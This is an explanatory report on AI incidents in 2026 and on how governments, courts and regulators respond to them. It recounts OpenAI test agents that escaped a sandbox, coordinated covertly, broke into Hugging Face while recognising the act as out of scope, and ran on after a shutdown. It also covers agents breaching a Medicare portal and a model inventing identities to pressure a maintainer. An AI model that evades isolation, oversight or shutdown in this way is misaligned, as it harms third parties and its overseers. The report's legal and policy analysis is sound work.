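# How Governments Respond When an AI System Causes Harm: Blame, Liability, Shutdown Orders and Force

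## AI systems that cause harm, and the people and authorities involved

When an AI system destroys data, breaks into a computer network or contributes to a death, a government's courts can make somebody pay compensation, its prosecutors can bring charges, and its regulators or ministers can order the system shut down. In more serious cases, the government can take control of the company, and if the system runs in another country, it can press that country's government to act or use force. Legislators wrote most of these powers before AI existed, with human wrongdoers, faulty products and hostile states in mind, and people disagree about how well they fit software that acts by itself. Much of the disagreement concerns the developer, the company that trains an AI model, as distinct from those who build on the model, run it or use it.

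The best-documented case so far happened in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI systems on its own computers when they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Two of them, the commercial product GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company never meant to release, were involved in the break-in. Both were frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and both ran as AI agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools so it can take actions as well as produce text.

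In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products because it wanted to measure the upper limit of the models' ability. It relied on isolation for safety. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed virtual computer, and could reach one shared internal service to fetch software packages.

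Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves. Agents that were stuck did not give up. From 8 July they used flaws in the package service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a safety research group.)

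Accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face's investigators, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thought the intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' transcripts, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the flag but assumed the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a flag was obtained, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

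The agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July and remained active there until 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Because the incident caused no casualties, it offers limited evidence of how a government would respond to a lethal accident.

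Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its own monitoring. On 16 July it published a notice and said that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data were safe. On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents had also broken into one of its research clusters. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in its own clean-up. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day, nine days after the first break-in and four days after Hugging Face's notice, and told the public on 21 July.

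It is unclear how much Hugging Face did to stop the attack. OpenAI (2026) credited the company with detecting and stopping it, as does the law professor Oren Perez in *The Law of Stop* (2026). But the attack also ended to some extent because its agents stopped running. Wijk and colleagues add that by the morning of 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator they could identify, and that what the agents took had been useless for the purpose.

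Nearly all of this comes from the two companies and from an inquiry that OpenAI invited. The investigators took no payment, but they spent only six days on the premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Much of the argument about fault depends on what OpenAI knew in May and June, and the evidence for that comes mainly from OpenAI's own account.

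### Misuse, malfunction and unauthorised means

Harm from an AI system can come about in at least three ways, and they raise different questions about blame.

A person can misuse an AI system. Florida has sued OpenAI and, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, has a separate criminal investigation open over a shooting at Florida State University. British Columbia has sued over a mass shooting there, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. In such cases a person caused the harm deliberately, and the dispute is over whether the company should have refused to help, noticed the danger or warned someone.

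A system can also malfunction. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site with a false tip about an unsolved murder while it was inventing and performing sample tasks on random web pages. The tip ended up as spam and no detective saw it, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The obvious comparison is to a defective product, and a court would ask how the system was designed and tested.

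In the Hugging Face incident, the system pursued its task by means nobody had authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did the same during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its task was to break into a simulated network, but it also invented identities and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malware. Anthropic found it hard to redirect the model even by telling it that the people were real. Anthropic models also broke into three organisations during exercises that the models' instructions described as fictional. In those cases, however, the hacking was assigned, and the fault lay in a test set-up that left real networks within reach.

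Blame is hardest to assign when a system has used unauthorised means, because the usual grounds for it are missing. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so no person had the intention that a misuser has. The models also hadn't failed in the way a faulty brake fails, since the damage came from the same abilities that were being measured, persistence and skill at finding security holes.

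The agents' transcripts contain the closest thing to evidence of a guilty mind. An early report by Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee's impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had recognised in their reasoning that the activity was out of scope and unethical, but had joined anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly took part. A human burglar who left such notes would have little defence. Whether a model's written reasoning amounts to knowledge in the legal sense is an open question, but answering it would not help a court much, because a court cannot fine or imprison a model. It has to find a person or company to hold responsible, and the people at OpenAI did not know that the attack was going on.

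OpenAI and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, who has sued the company, disagree about whether it should have expected the incident. OpenAI describes it as an outlier, a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Bonta calls it a "predictable result" of the company's culture, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Both have a point. Hardly anyone could have foreseen the exact route from a package service to Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI itself writes that reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend, is a common problem in training and evaluation, and by 5 July its staff had seen agents use that same package service to break the rules of the test.

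### Who could have prevented what

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline and closed the security holes they knew of, and the company resumed testing on 7 July. The managers who handled the July alarm did not understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed these signs and failed to act on them.

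OpenAI already had an automatic reviewer in its commercial products. It afterwards ran this over a sample of the July transcripts and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Testers leave out safeguards because a model that refuses to hack shows nothing about how well it can hack. That justifies removing the filters, but it is a much weaker reason to go without a monitor, which could have alerted staff without making the model any less capable.

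In July OpenAI was also the deployer, the person or company that puts an AI system to use, and its own staff were the users. In ordinary commerce these are separate parties, and each can blame the others. The distinction has already caused confusion in this case. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the model as one that OpenAI "released", whereas OpenAI says it was an internal prototype. A deployer can keep an agent away from accounts it does not need, and can rehearse stopping it. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a drill, run with agents working as a team, to check whether an agent that has received the order to stand down has lost its access and stopped all activity.

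Testing contractors can also be involved. Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests in which models from Meta and Google broke into other companies' systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given the models access to the internet. A contractor can prevent this by checking that the test environment is isolated before the test begins. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI ran everything itself, and ExploitGym's makers were not involved.

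Suppliers and cloud hosts had less information to act on. OpenAI ran the package service, a product of the software company JFrog, on its own machines. It reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and within days the agents were using another that nobody had known about. The agents also took over an application that a customer had hosted with the cloud company Modal and left open without a password, and they launched attacks from it. They did not breach Modal's own platform. A host can cut off a customer's machine, but it often cannot tell a hijacked application from a busy one.

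Hugging Face had two flaws in the software that processes datasets, and some of its users had left working credentials in public view. The attackers spread through its systems over a weekend, and it has since fixed the flaws and changed its alarms so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. These failings are a weak reason to shift blame to Hugging Face. KQED likens the credentials and database that the agents reached to a bank's vault, which is not out in the open. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own network but could not shut them down. The commercial models it first tried to use in its investigation refused to analyse the attack logs, so it had to use an open model on its own hardware.

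OpenAI stands out among these parties because it had the earliest warnings, it alone could see what the agents were writing, and it could halt all of them. Whether the law gives these facts the weight they seem to deserve depends on which branch of the state is responding.

### What the state can do, and to what end

When an AI system causes harm, a state may try to compensate the victim, punish whoever was at fault, or stop the system from doing more harm. Each aim involves different officials and requires different proof.

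Civil courts decide compensation. Under negligence, a company is liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it is liable even if it took such care. The difference would be large for OpenAI, because the alarms of May, June and July would be central to a negligence case but would hardly matter under strict liability. Courts can also order a company to stop doing something. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a private suit seeking such an order. The suit's central claim is that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

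Prosecutors are mainly responsible for punishment. They need a person or company to charge and, for most serious offences, evidence of what that defendant knew or intended. Regulators can also impose fines, but their more distinctive powers are to demand information and set conditions in advance. Where a statute allows it, they can issue a shutdown order, which is a binding command from a public authority to suspend, restrict or switch off an AI system. Perez notes that the US Congress has not enacted a general scheme for stopping AI systems, although a bill to create one is pending.

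The executive can sometimes move faster by using an emergency power, a legal authority to act immediately, with the hearing or review afterwards. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

When the harm crosses a border, diplomats become involved and, as a last resort, so do armed forces. They depend on attribution, which means finding out which system, company or state an act came from. Legal responsibility is a separate question. Between governments, it falls under the law of state responsibility, the international rules on when a state answers for a wrongful act and what it then owes. Attribution can fail even when the evidence is fairly good. The research lab Transluce found attempts in May and June to hack a Canadian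 government site that resembled the work of OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute them to those agents.

The aims also work on different timescales. A damages award may arrive years after the event, and an order to stop compensates nobody. In July, there would have been nobody to address an order to until the 20th, because until then not even OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. From that day OpenAI was shutting things down unprompted. It reported that the prototype's whole model family was switched off by 23 July, but found another copy running on 29 July. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. For most of this incident, OpenAI lacked the knowledge to stop its agents more than it lacked the means.

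A government facing a worse incident would likewise depend on the developer for logs, expertise and the quickest way to shut the system down. It may also regard the company as a national asset. It is therefore unclear whether the government would turn against the developer, though the record of 2026 offers some evidence. Whether a government reacts with anger or forbearance does not settle what it should do, which of these powers it should use, or within what limits.

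## Whom governments have blamed so far

Officials who commented on the AI incidents of 2026 nearly always held the developer responsible, but they responded mildly, mostly with inquiries, voluntary commitments and plans for laws. The United States and Australia reacted most fully. They make a useful comparison because OpenAI is a domestic company in the United States and a foreign one in Australia.

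### The United States

Most of the pressure on OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack came from outside the White House. California sued, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, as Axios reported. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. But according to Axios, the FTC began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so its investigation is poor evidence of how the federal government reacts to an incident.

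President Trump responded by making an agreement with the industry. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. The same day, according to the Associated Press, Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Four days later, Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new official term for AI.

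In the one-page Accord, the companies agreed to monitor their models in training and in use, keep an internal team that checks the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee both the team and the auditor. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that signing was voluntary, that the text leaves legislation for later, and that the president described the approach as "self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the event the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

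On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is another of its four leaders, so the official whose agency is investigating the developers also helps decide how the government will cooperate with them.

The Force's first case came within days. Anthropic disclosed that it had asked a model under test to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site and submitted that instead. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete visa applications, filed in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself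 had reported the episode to the government.

This incident was about as harmless as such an incident can be, yet the Force responded with its first directive, which told all AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it at once. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers. In a message quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They also complained of delayed notification. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the Force wanted companies to cooperate with law enforcement and called disclosure "not optional".

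Clayton went further in a television interview on 17 October. He said of AI products that hack government or private websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." According to MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, he rejected the idea that an AI system's autonomy could absolve its developer. He also said the Force had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat.

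The administration has used "responsible" in two senses. Clayton meant that a developer must answer for what its product does. The Accord calls every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", but there the word mainly means that the company is in charge of safety, so the government need not be. A company gives up little by accepting the second meaning. Clayton's meaning has consequences only if somebody can enforce it, and it is doubtful that the October directive gave anyone that power. The Force had no charter when it issued the directive, and a week later Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration.

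The steps since then have been mostly procedural. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, and it commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, took on the job of designing a process for developers to report incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for preparing for incidents during training, and these too are voluntary.

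At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards. Officials also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December the Force met the companies that had signed the Accord and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company is to have an internal monitoring team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by 31 January. Missing a date would embarrass a company, but the Accord gives the government no power to penalize it.

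### Australia

The Medicare case is unusually well documented because on 23 November the minister for government services gave Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a senator had requested. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was working on a research task about medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one government health body, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

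OpenAI's security team had written up the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after the write-up. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the message in a daily sweep the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

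Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He blamed OpenAI and objected most to the delay. Altman conceded that the company had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's coverage. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October.

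Albanese's complaint is fair about the four weeks in which OpenAI knew of the breach and kept quiet. Before August the company had not noticed it, which is a failure of monitoring more than of candour. The government was slow too, as its own agencies accounted for nine of the roughly 92 days it took the prime minister's office to hear of the breach. According to HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*, the agency's security fell short of current best practice. The tabled messages also show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

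Two bodies then proposed reforms. A bipartisan parliamentary committee, set up in August before the government knew of the breach, wrote to Albanese on 12 October. It wanted independent experts placed inside the leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents. It also wanted companies to give Australian security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Albanese had also asked a group of government departments and agencies for a rapid review. On 10 November he released the group's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but he did not release the findings behind them, so outsiders can't check whether the group faulted OpenAI, the agency or both.

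Albanese announced that a bill the government plans to introduce in 2027 would require companies to report incidents and allow a new AI safety regulator to impose significant penalties. The recommendations are more cautious. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government will also consider six obligations for AI companies, listed in UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, including maintaining safety controls throughout a model's development and allowing outsiders to assess the model. Officials will study a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

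None of this is likely to lead to consequences for OpenAI over what happened in June. Albanese described the breach as minor. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told Parliament they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also reports that the agent broke no current law. If so, there was no crime to report. If there was any doubt about the law, though, the government could presumably have reported the matter to its own police, since the victim was a government agency, but it chose to write new rules instead.

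### Canada and the European Union

Canada had much less evidence, since Transluce could not firmly attribute the attempts on the website of Library and Archives Canada, the national archive, to OpenAI. Transluce described the activity there on 28 May and 9 June as "apparently failed rudimentary hacking attempts". It told the Canadian government on 28 September. The government replied that it was aware of the reports and saw no sign of a compromise, and it opened a review. Its statement did not accuse OpenAI, which said it was in contact with the officials in charge.

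The European Union already had a reporting duty before these incidents. Its AI Act of 2024 requires the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. The duty would fit the 2026 cases poorly. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, such as a death, serious harm to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a few stray visa forms do not meet that definition. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market, which would seem to exclude one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. The Act, as adopted, gave the Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose models only from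 2 August 2026, after both the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack.

| Incident | How the authorities learned of it | Whom officials blamed | What had followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July (US) | Hugging Face informed law enforcement; OpenAI identified itself publicly on 21 July | OpenAI, whose culture California's attorney general faulted | A lawsuit by California and a Senate inquiry |
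| Visa applications, May and August (US) | Anthropic reported them | Anthropic, and by extension any developer whose product does such things | A directive to all developers; voluntary practices; work on reporting standards |
| Medicare portal, June (Australia) | OpenAI emailed a public inbox on 10 September | OpenAI, mainly for the delay | Two sets of reform proposals and a bill planned for 2027; no police investigation |
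| Library and Archives Canada, May and June | Transluce reported the attempts on 28 September | Nobody, in the government's first statement | A government review |

### How people assign blame for AI harm

Officials could have blamed the AI system itself, or treated its behaviour as an accident that was nobody's fault. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in PNAS, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that the public often blames the system because modern AI seems to act on its own, its workings are opaque, and it is more visible than the institutions behind it. Scholars have usually dismissed this reaction as scapegoating, since it distracts from the people who designed and deployed the system. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but they think the blame contains information about what went wrong.

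One article sorts complaints about AI systems into three kinds. People may say that they do not understand how the system reached its result, which points to a lack of transparency. They may say that it overruled them or left them no way to intervene, which suggests that an institution has handed too much authority to a machine. Or they may condemn the outcome as unacceptable, which suggests that the system's design or use broke a shared norm. The article's main example is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that the company used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care, knowing that fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies this and says that human reviewers made the decisions.

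Killoran and Park report no experiment of their own and give no figures for how common each complaint is or how reliably it leads to the real cause. Some of the studies they cite do measure blame. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Magar and Scheutz surveyed people about a military dilemma in which a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had to either launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk a child's life, or call off the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Of the respondents, 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI and 51% about the drone. Those who were comfortable mostly held all three to the same standard, and more than 80% said the strike should go ahead, but they blamed the human and the machines differently.

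*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2025), by McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, comes closer to the situation governments face. It compares harms done by human drivers and soldiers with identical harms done by self-driving cars and robot soldiers. Participants blamed people less when they had handed the task to a machine than when they had done it themselves. The less involved the human was, the more participants blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives.

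If officials think as these participants did, they would blame the developer most heavily in the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models and there was no customer to share the blame. Officials did roughly that, although they have advisers and political interests that survey participants do not, and the studies used invented cases.

Official language has been less consistent. Albanese's media release blamed the software, describing "a rogue AI agent" that had infiltrated government websites, even though his policy was aimed at the company. His home affairs minister, Tony Burke, was blunter, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". He was rejecting in advance the excuse that a system's autonomy clears the people who built it, which worries Killoran and Park. But Albanese and the Force also both complained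 about late notice, and that complaint fits none of the three kinds well. Killoran and Park had in mind patients and other people whom an AI system has harmed directly. A government also wants to know early so that it can protect other systems and avoid learning of a breach from the press.

Governments could also assign blame easily in these cases because the developers had identified themselves by the time governments reacted. The research institute RAND examined a harder situation in its *Robot Insurgency* exercise (2025), in which players acted as US officials dealing with a major cyberattack and did not at first know who or what was behind it. That uncertainty shaped their choices, since a response suited to a hostile state may be useless or dangerous against an AI system that no state controls. Canada's muted response fits the same pattern on a small scale, because a government that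 can't tell whose agents tried to break in has nobody to hold responsible.

### Why some reactions were harsher than others

The amount of visible harm only partly explains how governments have responded. The attack on Hugging Face led to a lawsuit and a Senate inquiry, which suggests that damage matters. But 20 unprocessed visa forms prompted the White House task force's first directive, and a breach that Albanese described as minor led to the most ambitious set of reforms. The harshest federal step of the year, the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, followed no visible harm. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the government claimed to have found a way around one model's safeguards, and that Anthropic did not consider this serious enough to justify the order.

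However, these incidents do not test the explanation very well, because none of them was severe. Governments have reacted more harshly where people have been shot, as in Florida, which is conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI. The Australian police have not opened one. Perhaps harm matters a great deal to governments once somebody is hurt, and they respond mostly to other things when nobody is.

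Late disclosure better explains whom governments blame, at least in Australia. Albanese complained of it, his government put a reporting duty near the top of its plans, and timely reports are expected to earn companies some protection from penalties. The October warning in Washington also cited delayed notification. The visa case fits only partly, because Anthropic came forward on its own, though not until October, months after the first forms were submitted. Google was arguably worse. Its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, and Google disclosed this on 18 September, only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. The Force did not exist yet, so it may have made its first example of Anthropic simply because Anthropic's disclosure was the first it received. Late disclosure therefore explains why governments have asked for earlier notice better than it explains how harshly they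 have treated any one company.

States also depend on these companies, which could make them lenient. HeadTopics reports that the Australian government wants the leading AI companies to build data centres in the country, and that threatening executives with prison could deter them. Australia's cybersecurity agency used AI tools to help compile the annual report in which it warned in October of new threats from the unintended actions of AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. But the government still refused OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption from copyright law, as Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes. The US administration also barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products in February, even though the US military had used the company's Claude models to prepare strikes on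 Iran, as Mother Jones' *Trump blocks foreigners from using Anthropic's latest AI tech* (2026) recounts.

That ban came out of a quarrel over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It points to a rival explanation, that a developer's treatment depends on its standing with the people in power. Albergotti raised the possibility that the June order was political retribution. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors in October that its positions on AI policy could lead government bodies to target it "disproportionately or selectively". Companies list many risks in such filings that never materialise, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* notes that the filing does not establish that the administration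 has acted against Anthropic's staff. Politics probably played some part in the events of February and June, but it is not needed to explain October, when the Force made the same demand of every developer and then kept working with Anthropic as one of the Accord's signatories.

Rivalry between countries best explains the difference between the United States and Australia. Trump created the Force to keep the United States in the lead, and Clayton has said he does not want to hold developers back. The Justice Department's new task force is also meant to protect American leadership in AI, and to pursue misuse by foreign states and criminals, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Australia, which has no leading developer to protect, has gone further. It plans to set up a regulator and may create a new crime. The June order is again the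 exception, since Albergotti thought it could hurt the United States in its technology race with China.

A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, though, because their governments also differ in party and in their general attitude to regulation. It is also politically easier to blame a foreign company than a domestic one, whether or not there is an AI race.

### Accountability or forbearance

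Arguably, governments are beginning to hold developers to account. A senior US official rejected autonomy as an excuse, six companies accepted outside audits, and Australia promised a regulator with the power to impose penalties. All of this happened within weeks of the autumn's disclosures, and legislatures rarely move faster. The companies have also changed their behaviour. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet improperly. Crowell & Moring note that state attorneys general and foreign authorities are investigating alleged harms more aggressively. A company with little to fear from the White House may therefore still face investigation elsewhere.

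Nearly everything that would hurt a developer is voluntary, undecided or in the future. Australia did not punish a breach of its own systems, and the US government has mostly responded to incidents by asking for information. The companies seem comfortable with what governments have asked for so far. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian Parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, which suggests that they do not expect such a law to burden them much. They may also want their competitors to face the same duty.

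Governments have responded mildly so far, but it's less clear that this is because they want what the companies build. Even a government indifferent to AI would hardly have punished anyone over visa forms that nobody processed or statistics that contained no personal records. Small harms and a wish to protect the industry would both lead to leniency, and the incidents of 2026 don't show which explains it. The June order shows that the US government will act against a developer it has relied on when it sees a threat to national security, or when it has fallen out with the company. The next evidence will come in 2027, when the Force is due to make its recommendations (in February, if it keeps to its timetable) and Australia's government plans to bring its bill to Parliament. Either could turn requests that the companies have welcomed into duties backed by penalties.

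## Civil liability for harm done by an AI system

If one firm's AI agent hacks another company's servers, that company can already sue under tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause other than by breaking a contract. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case. What the victim must prove depends on whether its claim is based on negligence, product liability or strict liability.

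Suppose a developer is testing an agent, and the agent breaks into the servers of an online shop that has never dealt with the developer, copies code and corrupts files. The shop spends $3 million on investigators and replacement machines and loses $5 million in sales while its site is down. The sums are invented, but the other facts are close to those of the Hugging Face incident.

### Negligence

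To win in negligence, the shop must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Proving a duty is seldom the main obstacle when someone's conduct endangers other people or their property, but it becomes one when the victim has lost only money.

A court decides breach by comparing what the developer did with what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Under a rule of thumb that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the test had a 5% chance of causing the shop's $8 million loss, the expected harm was $400,000, and a developer that declined to spend $100,000 on a monitor was careless. A court could give great weight to the fact that in July OpenAI already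 had an automatic reviewer and had received several alarms.

Other victims would find it harder to win compensation. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, compares the breach inquiry to one after a car accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip at all. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have trained a model with poorly understood abilities. A developer that took every customary precaution would then owe the shop nothing, even if its engineers knew that the precautions might fail. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his position, Weil says that other legal scholars dispute only minor points of his account of existing law, but that his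 proposals for changing it are much more controversial.

Foreseeability is a smaller obstacle to liability than it may seem. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Courts generally ask whether the defendant should have expected this kind of harm, and they do not require it to have predicted exactly how the harm would happen. A break-in is an obvious risk of testing an agent's hacking ability. The developer might reply that the agent's own decision broke the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the harm, as a criminal's deliberate act sometimes does. That reply is weak, because the law makes this exception for people who can themselves be held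 responsible, and the sandbox was meant to guard against such a decision.

The shop must also show whose agent it was. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, which had to stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. A plaintiff may be able to start a lawsuit with such a clue but would struggle to win without the developer's logs. US courts can order a defendant to hand over documents, though usually only after the claim has survived a first attempt to dismiss it.

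If the shop had left a known security hole open, a California court would reduce the award by the shop's share of the fault. A 20% share would reduce an $8 million award to $6.4 million.

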